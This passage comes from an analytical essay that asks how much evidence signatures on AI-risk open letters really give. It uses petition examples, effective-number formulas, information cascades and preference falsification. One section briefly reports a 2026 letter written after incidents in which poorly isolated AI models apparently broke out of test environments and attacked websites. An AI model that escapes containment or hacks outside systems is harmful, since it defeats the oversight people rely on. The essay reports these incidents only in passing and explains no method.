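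Lynas also moved towards a position that the US National Academies of Sciences had endorsed after reviewing the evidence, whereas Hinton and Bengio had no such consensus to move towards. Lyons and colleagues warned that a conversion away from the scientific consensus might affect audiences differently, and that people could use conversion stories to mislead the public. A former vaccine researcher who turned against vaccines could tell much the same story as Lynas. If audiences found the researcher just as persuasive, they would be responding to a feature of the story that doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones.

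### Newspapers and a journal that took sides

Voters seem to discount newspaper endorsements that match the paper's political leaning, as they should. Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, compared which candidates American voters said they supported before and after newspapers published their endorsements. Voters became more likely to support the endorsed candidate, but an endorsement of a Democrat influenced them less if it came from a left-leaning newspaper than if it came from a neutral or right-leaning one. The same pattern held for Republicans endorsed by right-leaning newspapers.

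This finding fits the argument that a biased adviser is most informative when he goes against his bias. It is also better evidence about behaviour outside the laboratory than most of the experiments, since the voters were reacting to real newspapers during a campaign. But only the direction of the difference is clearly rational, because voters could discount predictable endorsements and still give surprising ones too much weight.

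An endorsement can also change what people think of the endorser. The journal *Nature* supported Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) showed some Americans a message about the endorsement and compared them with people who hadn't seen it. Trump supporters who saw it trusted *Nature* much less and were less likely to request its articles on vaccines. They also had less trust in scientists in general. Biden supporters' trust barely changed, and Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

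*Nature* had no special expertise in choosing presidents, and its readers could easily see the endorsement as partisan. AI researchers who sign a warning about AI are at least speaking about their own field. But anyone who comes to see the warning as a political position may start to distrust the researchers on questions where their expertise is much stronger, such as what current systems can do.

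## What does a signature on an AI risk statement show?

Someone who trusts the AI researchers who signed a warning still needs to know what they agreed to. Signatories of the 22-word extinction statement agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...".

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement when it came out, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). More than 100 were professors of AI. The heads of three leading laboratories also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from the leadership of Meta, where LeCun worked, had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The Center confirmed the signatures by email or personal contact, which keeps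 out fake names but doesn't show how much thought anyone gave to the text.

The Center for AI Safety wrote on the statement's web page that experts can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many of them shared that concern. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose ten engineers at a laboratory all worry about extinction, but each assumes that the other nine would laugh. If all ten names appear on a public list, the engineers learn that their colleagues share the worry and can discuss it openly, but they learn nothing new about AI. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private.

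A signature mainly shows what the signer thinks, so it is informative only to people who didn't already know. Anyone who had read Hinton's interview of 1 May or Russell's book learned almost nothing from their signatures. Most outsiders learned more from the signatures of people who had not campaigned on extinction risk, such as Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Russell, and David Silver, who helped develop the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

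### What the sentence leaves open

The statement contains no probability, date or policy. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 50% could honestly sign it, and so could one who puts it at 0.1%, because 0.1% of eight billion people is eight million expected deaths, more than the roughly seven million COVID-19 deaths that countries have reported. One signatory may expect the danger within five years and another within a hundred. Altman supported government licences for the most advanced models, while Hinton had just called a pause unrealistic, and neither had to change his position to sign. An observer can infer little more than that an honest signatory does not consider the risk negligible.

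Hendrycks deliberately kept the text short, telling Roose that he didn't want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because that would dilute the message. More people will sign a vaguer text, but readers learn less from each signature about what the signer believes. Imagine 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 put the chance of extinction above 10%, 400 put it between 1% and 10%, and the rest put it lower. A statement that the chance exceeds 10% could get at most 100 honest signatures, while a statement that it exceeds 1% could get up to 500. The second list would look five times as impressive, even though the researchers' opinions were the same.

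### People who signed the pause letter without agreeing with it

The pause letter was longer than the extinction statement and asked for something specific, so a signature on it should reveal more. In the spring of 2023, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked early signatories why they had signed (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). They wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses they could find, and to nearly all the early signatories from MIT, who they thought would be more likely to reply. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

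Almost none of the participants had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter's request and the reasons for it were both wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

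They had signed for other reasons. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought it made caution somewhat easier for companies to justify. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to get regulators' attention. Many participants were thinking about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs or the power of a few companies. But James Koppel, who trains software engineers, argued that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build it. The letter passed 50,000 signatures within two months, but that total doesn't show how many people signed for each reason.

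Struckman and Kupiec wrote the study for a university course, nobody peer-reviewed it, and they acknowledge that the sample was very small and biased. The study also has a version of the problem it investigates, since about three-quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of the 37 contributors did not foresee an apocalypse. The share of everyone contacted who did not foresee one could then be anywhere from 21%, if all 106 non-contributors did, to 95%, if none of them did. Signatories with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves than those who meant what they had signed.

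The study still shows, from Vardi's case alone, that respected experts sometimes sign letters they mostly reject, but it can't show how common this is.

A one-sentence statement avoids part of this problem, because signatories can't agree with one line while disagreeing with the rest. A signatory of the extinction statement could hardly treat extinction as a side issue. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that an AI system might optimise the goal people gave it, with results they hadn't wanted. He later signed the extinction statement, so at least one signatory of the pause letter was prepared to endorse the stronger concern by itself. But someone could also sign the extinction statement for Winfield's reason. A researcher who thinks extinction very unlikely might sign because he wants governments to regulate AI for other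 reasons and expects this sentence to make them listen.

### How many people did not sign?

To interpret a total of 350, an observer would need to know how many people the organisers asked, how many of those refused, and how many comparable people never heard about the statement. A list of signatories contains none of these numbers. If nobody signs without agreeing, the total comes from four quantities:

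signatures = people in the field × share who agree × share of those who receive the text × share of those who sign

The table shows two ways to get 350 signatures from an invented field of 17,500 people.

| | Little agreement | Wide agreement |
|---|---|---|
| People who agree | 2%, or 350 | 40%, or 7,000 |
| Those among them who receive the text | 100%, or 350 | 10%, or 700 |
| Those among them who sign | 100%, or 350 | 50%, or 350 |

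The wide-agreement column is more realistic, because no organiser reaches everybody and some people never sign anything. In a field of that size, 350 honest signatures would probably mean that more than 2% agreed. But the size of the field is debatable. It could be a few thousand people if only those who study advanced AI systems count, or several hundred thousand if everyone who works with machine learning counts. Vardi also shows that the assumption about honest signatures can fail.

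The people who received the text were also not a random sample. According to Roose, the organisers first shared it with a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and it then reached several major laboratories, where some employees signed. The signatories were self-selected, so they may not be representative of AI researchers as a whole. Some may also have signed because Hinton had, which would make their signatures weaker evidence than independent ones. Only a survey that picks researchers at random and records who declines to answer can give a reliable percentage of researchers who agree with the statement.

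The total is good evidence for the more modest claim that concern about extinction isn't limited to a few people. Hendrycks told Roose that many people, even in AI, believed there were only "a handful of doomers". If "doomer" just means someone who takes extinction seriously, the more than 350 verified names refute that belief, regardless of how many people didn't sign.

For a small group, we can calculate the share who signed, as with the three Turing laureates, two of whom did. But organisers may pick the group after seeing who signed. The Center for AI Safety advertised that both authors of the standard AI textbook had signed, but for the standard textbook on reinforcement learning it mentioned only "an author". That was Barto, whose co-author, Richard Sutton, wasn't on the list. With hundreds of names to choose from, a press officer can easily find an impressive category in which everyone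 signed. A sceptical reader can avoid this problem by choosing a category before counting, such as all living Turing Award winners who worked on AI.

### Petitions on the losing side

Long lists of scientists have also supported claims that turned out to be wrong. The Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine launched the Oregon Petition in 1998, and its signatories denied that there was convincing evidence that greenhouse gases would cause catastrophic warming. More than 31,000 Americans signed. A bachelor's degree in science was enough to qualify, and more than ten million Americans have one, so the signatories made up about 0.3% of those eligible. The organisers counted 39 climatologists among them. The checks were poor at first, and pranksters added Geri Halliwell of the Spice Girls.

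In 2001 Scientific American followed up a random sample of 30 of the petition's signatories who claimed a doctorate in a climate-related field, and could identify 26. Eleven still agreed with the petition, six said they wouldn't sign it again, three didn't remember it, one had died, and five never answered. A journalist could do the same with the extinction statement in a few weeks, and the results would probably be more informative than another hundred signatures.

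In 2001 the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, released *A Scientific Dissent from Darwinism*, a list of scientists who were sceptical that random mutation and natural selection could account for the complexity of life. The list later passed 1,000 names. The wording was loose enough that a biologist who fully accepts evolution but thinks other processes also shaped it could have signed. The biologist Stanley Salthe told the *New York Times* in 2006 that he had signed "in irritation" and hadn't known what the Discovery Institute was. Salthe's case resembles Vardi's, except that the organisers of Salthe's list later used it against a well-established theory.

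In 2003, the National Center for Science Education parodied the Discovery Institute's list with Project Steve, a statement in support of evolution that only scientists named Steve, or a variant such as Stephanie, may sign. It has more than 1,400 signatories. About 1% of Americans have such a name, and a scientist's first name has practically nothing to do with their view of evolution. If scientists with other names would sign at the same rate, 1,400 Steves represent about 140,000 supporters. Project Steve therefore provides a rough way to estimate total support from the number of signatories, which the Discovery Institute's list doesn't.

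The extinction statement differs from the Oregon Petition most clearly in who signed it. Hinton and Bengio were the two most cited computer scientists in the world, according to the press release, whereas hardly any of the Oregon signatories studied the climate. The Center also checked identities from the start. And the Oregon signatories contradicted a large body of measurements, while no comparable measurements show that advanced AI will be safe.

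The lists are alike in other ways. An organisation with a cause wrote each text in words that people with quite different views could accept, decided whom to approach, and published the names of those who agreed. The Center would have done all of this whether or not AI was dangerous. People can find out whether the Earth is warming without a petition, but the science of AI risk is not settled, and they turn to the extinction statement because they have so little other evidence.

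### Later statements and what they cost

Organisers have since tried other wordings. The table compares four texts and gives, for each, a reason someone who doubts that AI will cause extinction might still sign it.

| Text | Early count | What signatories want | A doubter's reason to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Over 350 | Priority for reducing extinction risk | Even a very small chance matters |
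| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Over 800 | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Fear of unemployment or lost freedom |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,134 | US support for tools to slow automated AI research | A wish to have brakes, even if nobody needs them yet |
| Letter on cyber-capable models, October 2026 | 463 | Isolation from the internet, an international body and incident reports | A wish to prevent hacking |

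The superintelligence statement is the strictest of the four, but its signature count is the hardest to interpret. The Future of Life Institute, which organised it, wanted no development of superintelligence before "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* put the count at over 800 at release, and the Institute reported more than 15,000 the same day. The Institute's list of open letters later showed 134,015. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, the forum user plex (2025) wondered whether the total included signatures from Eko, a campaigning site that seemed to check them less strictly.

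Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the signatories also included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. His signature and Prince Harry's suggest that people in very different parts of society share the worry. But like the chief executives polled at Yale, neither man has any special way to find out whether AI is dangerous. The same is true of most of the 134,015 signatories, so the growth of the list shows how popular the demand became but provides hardly any evidence about the risk.

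When a statement demands more, it can also be informative to see which earlier signatories don't sign. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists and politicians called for binding international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) notes that Musk had signed the pause letter, and Altman and Amodei the extinction statement, but none of them signed this call. A chief executive can call reducing extinction risk a priority without changing anything, and critics accused some of doing so for publicity, but binding rules could stop a product. Altman and Amodei may have had better reasons not to sign, however. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reports that the signatories did not specify the red lines. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and DeepMind's Ian Goodfellow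 signed despite this vagueness.

### The laboratory employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is unusual because every signatory had to come from a company that builds frontier AI. The signatories wrote that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of AI advancing faster than people can understand or control it. Employees can see unreleased models and know how much of their own work AI already does. Their signatures are therefore fairly good evidence that the companies really expect automation soon, but weaker evidence about what would happen afterwards.

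The letter asks only for preparations. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described it as a request for tools to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired how the wording attracted signatories. The drafters wrote of "pacing" instead of a pause, separated preparation from action, and didn't spell out the full existential threat. He also concluded that many employees of the major laboratories "are terrified", a claim that goes beyond the text they signed.

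People who signed the letter had different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented on its website that the world is in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Such comments are much more informative than signatures, but only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories left one.

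*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved on the first day, which allows a rough comparison between companies. It shows 533 signatures from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Google employs many times as many people as Anthropic, so a far smaller share of its staff signed. This could be because Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, because more of its staff heard about the letter in time, or because most people at Google don't work on AI. Not all the signatories were researchers; they included a recruiter at Anthropic and a content producer at Meta.

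Signing carried little risk for many employees. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Amodei signed it himself. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made supportive statements to CNN, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not respond in time. A signature from an employee of Meta or Google may therefore be stronger evidence of the signatory's own belief than one from an employee of a company whose chief executive had signed.

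The share of anonymous signatures gives a rough idea of how risky people thought it was to sign, though some people hide their names out of habit. In akrolsmir's copy, 267 of 1,134 signatures (24%) were anonymous. About half were anonymous in a letter in which Google and OpenAI staff backed Anthropic in a dispute with the US defence secretary, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic*. Six of 13 people stayed anonymous in a 2024 letter, mostly from current and former OpenAI staff, that accused AI companies of retaliating against people who raise safety concerns (The Verge, *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*). Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* under his own name while working at Anthropic, and he gave up far more to express concern when he resigned less than two months later.

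### A letter about incidents that had already happened

In October 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and several similar incidents, Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a letter about AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. The signatories asked developers to start by "air gapping" such models, which means keeping them off the internet and other outside networks. They also wanted an international body to set standards and record failures of containment. dpa-AFX counted 463 signatories from 34 countries. Six days after the letter came out, InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reported 499.

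According to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, University of Toronto professor David Lie said that he and his colleagues drafted the letter after talking to people in both AI and security. Nearly 70 of the signatories, or about one in seven, were Canadian. That share is high for a letter with signatories from 34 countries, even given Canada's strength in AI research, and it suggests that the letter spread largely through the drafters' own contacts.

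These signatures support their claim better than those on the extinction statement support theirs, because the claim is narrower and closer to what the signatories know. A computer security researcher has relevant experience for judging whether a test environment is likely to leak. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reported that the signatories also predicted that without immediate changes such incidents would continue and become "far more damaging" to critical infrastructure. If developers carry on as before, anyone can check this prediction within a few years. But a researcher could be sure that badly isolated models will keep breaking into websites and still consider extinction far-fetched.

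LeCun didn't sign. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that he has argued the incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of existential risk. But the signatories also blamed some of the incidents on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. He and they seem to agree on at least part of the diagnosis, so a reader who assumed he was rejecting everything in the letter would overestimate their disagreement.

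## How independent were the endorsements of one another?

Agreement among 350 researchers that a danger is real is very strong evidence if each of them investigated it separately, but it is worth no more than one researcher's opinion if only one investigated and the rest took her word for it. The people who signed the extinction statement in May 2023 were somewhere between these extremes.

### What 350 opinions are worth

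Statisticians can convert a group of overlapping opinions into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of opinions and r is the correlation between two people's errors. r is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same errors. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives the formula from how much a group's average varies by chance. If each opinion has variance v, the average of n independent opinions has variance v ÷ n. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1) × r, because shared errors don't cancel out. The effective number is the size of an independent group whose average would have the same variance.

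With a correlation of 0.3, 350 signatories count as about 3.3 independent ones (350 ÷ 105.7, where the denominator is 1 + 349 × 0.3). Ten signatories would count as 2.7, and a million would count as no more than 3.33 (1 ÷ 0.3).

| Correlation | 10 opinions | 350 opinions | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 19.0 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.55 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

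In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that these limits tend to be "remarkably low".

Nobody has measured how correlated the errors are among people who sign statements about AI. That would require asking them many related questions with known answers, and there are none about extinction. But Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, measured this correlation in other fields by recording whether each expert's estimate was above or below the true value. The average correlation was 0.32 among five property investment managers who forecast Dutch office rents, and about 0.55 among eight dispersion experts convened for a study by American and European nuclear authorities. All eight dispersion experts guessed too low on 8 of the 23 test questions. If they had made low guesses just as often but independently,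 they would probably have all guessed too low on one question at most.

Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of their panels, which they thought was less than many people would have expected. But most of the panels where they couldn't reject it had answered few test questions, so those panels may have had too little data. A correlation of 0.3 is a reasonable guess for AI researchers.

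As *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) states, the formula holds only if everyone is equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation. A list that includes both Hinton and a recent graduate meets neither condition. The formula also leaves out bias, which *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) treats as a separate factor in whether a group beats a single judge. If everyone overestimates a danger by the same amount, averaging their estimates won't correct the error.

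The effective number isn't enough to work out how often a majority is right, either. In an example from *The Phases of Hierarchy*, there is a probability r that everyone copies one shared answer, and otherwise each person decides alone. Suppose r is 0.3 and each of 350 people is right 70% of the time. The majority is almost certainly right when they decide alone and right 70% of the time when they copy, so overall it is right about 91% of the time. The effective number in this case is about three, but a majority of three independent people would be right only 78% of the time.

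An observer could also tell whether the people in this group had copied one another, because they would split about 245 to 105 if each decided alone and would all agree if they copied. A list of signatories doesn't allow this check, because people who disagree aren't on it.

Agreement between a few experts can also seem more reliable than it is. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, all 14 are wrong on about one question in 20 million. With a correlation of only 0.2 in the model's underlying variables, that rises to about one in 2,000.

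### How sensible people end up copying

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that people can stop using their own information without being lazy or timid. In its model, people choose one after another, and each sees what the earlier ones chose but not why.

Suppose researchers decide in turn whether to sign a warning that is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each has a private impression that is correct 70% of the time. The first two have favourable impressions and sign. The third has an unfavourable one, but she infers the first two's impressions from their signatures, counts two against one, and signs too. Everyone after her knows she would have signed either way, so they learn nothing from her signature. They are in the same position she was, so they also sign, whatever their own impressions.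 The list could reach 350 names and still reflect only the first two people's impressions.

The first two are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree and start a cascade, it is wrong about 15% of the time (9 ÷ 58). This assumes that someone with evenly balanced evidence follows her own impression. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, she tosses a coin instead, which makes the second choice less informative and raises the share of wrong cascades to about 25%. If all 350 had revealed their impressions before anyone decided, the majority would almost never have been wrong.

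A respected first signatory can make this worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a few early people can have a disproportionate effect, and that small changes in the model can turn an imitator into a leader. Suppose everyone knows that the first researcher's impressions are right 75% of the time and the others' are right 70% of the time. The second researcher and everyone after him should then follow the first, whatever their own impressions. The whole list is wrong 25% of the time, compared with 15% when the first researcher was no better than the rest.

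The organisers of the extinction statement showed it to Hinton and a few other prominent people before it reached the laboratories, so such a cascade was possible. Later signatories could not see who had refused. In the model, people see refusals as well as acceptances, and two early refusals would have started a cascade of refusals.

But the model applies best when people can see only one another's choices, and Hinton had explained his reasons in many interviews by the end of May 2023. People who can examine the reasons behind a choice may learn from it without giving up their own judgment. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that learning from others can pool information efficiently as well as block it.

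Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on so little information that a little contrary news can reverse them. Hinton and Bengio were still warning about extinction in 2026, after three years of news about AI. This is slight evidence that they weren't just following others, although people are reluctant to abandon a public position whatever the news.

### Shared evidence

People's judgments can be completely dependent on one another even if the people have never met. In *Belief Dependence* (2019), the philosopher Zach Barnett imagines millions of people who each work out the sex of a chicken from its strut. The method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies it. If they all say that a chicken is male, an observer should be 90% confident that it is, the same as if she had heard from only one of them. In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) similarly compares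 the testimony of ten identical experts who decide alone to checking the same evidence ten times.

GPT-4 may have been a shared source of error in 2023. Almost every AI researcher could try it, and if its fluency made human-level AI look closer than it was, thousands of them would have made the same mistake. But Hinton also had some evidence of his own from his failed attempts to find a brain-like algorithm that worked at scale, and Bengio had some from his work on a new way to train large networks. Their opinions were probably more independent than those of two signatories who had both become worried after using ChatGPT.

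### Friends, teachers and recruiters

AI research was a small field until recently, and its leading figures know one another well. Ilya Sutskever, who signed the extinction statement as OpenAI's chief scientist, had been Hinton's doctoral student. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory in Toronto after his doctorate, and he and Bengio were colleagues at Bell Labs. These connections make shared mistakes more likely, but they don't determine what someone thinks about extinction, as LeCun's disagreement with Hinton and Bengio shows.

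The Future of Life Institute recruited the pause letter's early signatories, personally approaching hundreds of researchers and people in industry weeks before it published the letter, according to Struckman and Kupiec. It could choose people it expected to agree. But the early signatories signed before there was a public list to copy, and more than a month before Hinton announced that he was leaving Google.

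Their reasons also varied. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan told Struckman and Kupiec about extreme competition between companies that feared one winner would take everything. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, thought there might be only one chance to get AI right, whereas software developers are used to correcting their mistakes. People who had copied one another would probably have given more similar answers, so this variety suggests the signatures were more independent. It also makes them weaker evidence of extinction risk, since many signatories were worried about something else.

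### Deference to famous names

Experts sometimes defer to prestige even on questions they could judge for themselves. In *Nobel and novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues asked researchers to review a finance paper written jointly by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the colleague's. More researchers also agreed to review the paper when the laureate's name was on it.

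These reviewers had the whole paper and knew the field. Researchers who received the one-sentence extinction statement had much less information, and most had never studied the subject. Hinton's name probably persuaded some people to read the statement and others to sign it, but the experiment used a finance paper, so it can't show how many.

Hinton's influence on one signatory, Bengio, is easier to trace. Bengio credits Hinton's Cambridge lecture for the step in his thinking from human-level to superhuman AI, but he had signed the pause letter about two months before Hinton gave it. Hinton therefore seems to have influenced how capable Bengio expected AI to become rather than whether he became worried, though the two may have talked before the lecture.

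Bengio also took an argument from Hinton, which is different from taking his word. Wright illustrates the difference with two experts, Iris and Jill. Iris is still thinking for herself if Jill explains her reasoning and Iris examines it before accepting the conclusion, but not if she accepts the conclusion simply because Jill does.

### Does a follower add anything?

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, so a rule that gave weight to every reliable person would count all of them. But Goldman thinks an outsider who has heard the guru should give the followers' agreement no extra weight.

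Goldman's argument uses likelihood ratios. Suppose Hinton raises the alarm 40% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't, a ratio of 2. A colleague then joins him 80% of the time, whether or not the danger is real. The chance of hearing from both is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% if the danger is real and 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% if it isn't, so the ratio is still 2. Goldman calls such a colleague a non-discriminating reflector. The ratio would be the same if the colleague joined Hinton only 40% of the time, so he doesn't have to be a slavish follower.

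The colleague adds evidence if he is more likely to join when the danger is real than when it isn't. If he joins 80% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, his joining multiplies the ratio of 2 by 1.6, which gives 3.2. Goldman describes two ways this could happen. The colleague might reach his view by a separate route, such as his own experiment, or he might listen to Hinton's reasons, look for objections Hinton had missed, and find none that works.

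In a 2013 paper that Barnett discusses, Jennifer Lackey challenged the idea that wholly dependent opinions are worthless. She argued that people who rely on a source often exercise judgment in doing so, for example by assessing its reliability and watching for signs that it is wrong. In her view, only people who parrot a source add nothing, and that is because they are being irrational, not because they are dependent. David Coady's *When experts disagree* (2006) also rejects Goldman's principle, arguing that it isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption.

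Barnett illustrates the dispute with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and Beth is right five times out of six. If Chad copies blindly, an outsider should remain 83% confident in their answer. If Chad checks it first and catches half of Beth's mistakes, his agreement raises the outsider's confidence to 91%. If he had worked independently and was as good as Beth, the outsider's confidence would be 96%. So someone who copies after checking can raise confidence by more than half as much as someone who works independently.

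Lackey is right that Chad's opinion counts when he checks Beth's answer, but Goldman's formula gives the same result, because Chad is then more likely to agree with Beth when she is right than when she is wrong. Barnett proposes asking whether an observer could have predicted the agreement. If the observer knew that Chad never changes an answer he has copied, she could predict that he would agree, so his checking would add nothing.

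In a more difficult example from Lackey, Chad copies Beth's answer without checking it, but first checks that she is generally reliable. Barnett replies that an outsider learns from Chad's agreement only that he trusts Beth, and so learns nothing new if they already knew that.

If someone signed the extinction statement because they trusted Hinton, their signature gives an observer almost no new evidence, since observers already knew that AI researchers respect him. A signature from someone who worked through Hinton's argument looking for flaws is much stronger evidence, but the list doesn't show which signers did this.

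By Barnett's test, Bengio's alarm counts for a lot, because nobody could have confidently predicted it from Hinton's. LeCun shared the Turing Award and much of his background with them, yet came to the opposite conclusion.

Dependence can make agreement more trustworthy. Two people who work separately and are each right 70% of the time will agree on a true claim 49% of the time and on a false one 9% of the time, a ratio of about 5.4. If discussing their reasons raises their agreement on true claims to 60% without raising it on false ones, the ratio rises to 6.7. Wright uses this general point against a proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that agreement is more reliable among experts who decide for themselves. Dellsén assumed that the two groups he compared were equally likely to agree on a true claim. The more dependent group agrees more often overall, so all of its extra agreement had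 to be on false claims. If he had instead assumed that the groups were equally likely to agree on a false claim, his result would have been reversed.

### The sceptics' opinions overlap too

Unworried researchers also share evidence, friends and arguments, so an observer who discounts the signatories' views for this reason should discount the sceptics' views too. Bengio says the arguments he once accepted for dismissing the risk were still common in the field in 2023. Researchers who picked up these arguments from colleagues and never tested them are close to being Goldman's reflectors.

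Experts may also share a bias. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. He worries even more about a bias that affects a whole field, because an outsider who asks for a second opinion will get one with the same bias. Many AI researchers work for companies that profit from AI, or hope to, which gives them a common reason to play down its dangers. Researchers at those companies who are worried about AI have the same incentive, so it is harder to attribute their views to it. But worried researchers also have interests in common, such as funding for safety research.

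Disagreement can be as uninformative as copying. Barnett describes a contrarian who always gives the opposite of Beth's answer, so anyone who knows his habit and her answer learns nothing from his. A researcher's opinion is similarly uninformative if he calls extinction risk absurd mainly because he dislikes the people who warn about it, or believes in it mainly because he distrusts technology companies.

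If the correlation within each camp is 0.3, then 3,500 sceptics have an effective number of 3.33 and 350 signatories have an effective number of 3.31, so the sceptics gain almost no advantage from having ten times as many people. Twenty people with a correlation of only 0.1 would have an effective number of 6.9, about twice that of either camp. Goldman likewise argued that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and depend less on one another. He thought that creationists, for example, would be no more credible than evolutionary scientists even if creationists outnumbered them.

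## Were researchers hiding their concern, before 2023 or since?

Some people who signed the extinction statement may have been worried for years and kept quiet because their colleagues thought the subject was ridiculous. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means stating a public opinion that differs from one's private one because of social pressure. If it was common among AI researchers, part of what changed in 2023 was what they were willing to say rather than what they believed.

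### How one timid person can silence a group

In Kuran's model, each person weighs the discomfort of misrepresenting her views against the penalty for voicing an unpopular one. The penalty shrinks as more people speak up, so each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before she will. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already used thresholds in the 1970s to explain why some crowds riot and others don't.

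Suppose ten researchers all think AI could cause extinction, but each will say so publicly only after a certain number of the others have. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The researcher with a threshold of 0 speaks regardless of what the others do. That prompts the one with a threshold of 1 to speak, then the one with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have spoken. If the second researcher's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first would still speak, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two people, so nobody would join her.

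An outsider comparing the two groups would see ten worried researchers in one and a lone eccentric in the other. She would probably conclude that the groups held very different opinions, when the only difference is that one person is slightly more timid.

The silent group can also start speaking suddenly. If any of the nine speaks for an unrelated reason, such as retiring, two people have now spoken and the other eight follow, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why the collapse of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone. He also pointed out that after such a change, people have a motive to claim that they had secretly supported the winning side. Statements made after May 2023 by researchers who said they had long been worried are therefore weaker evidence of earlier concern than anything researchers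 wrote before then.

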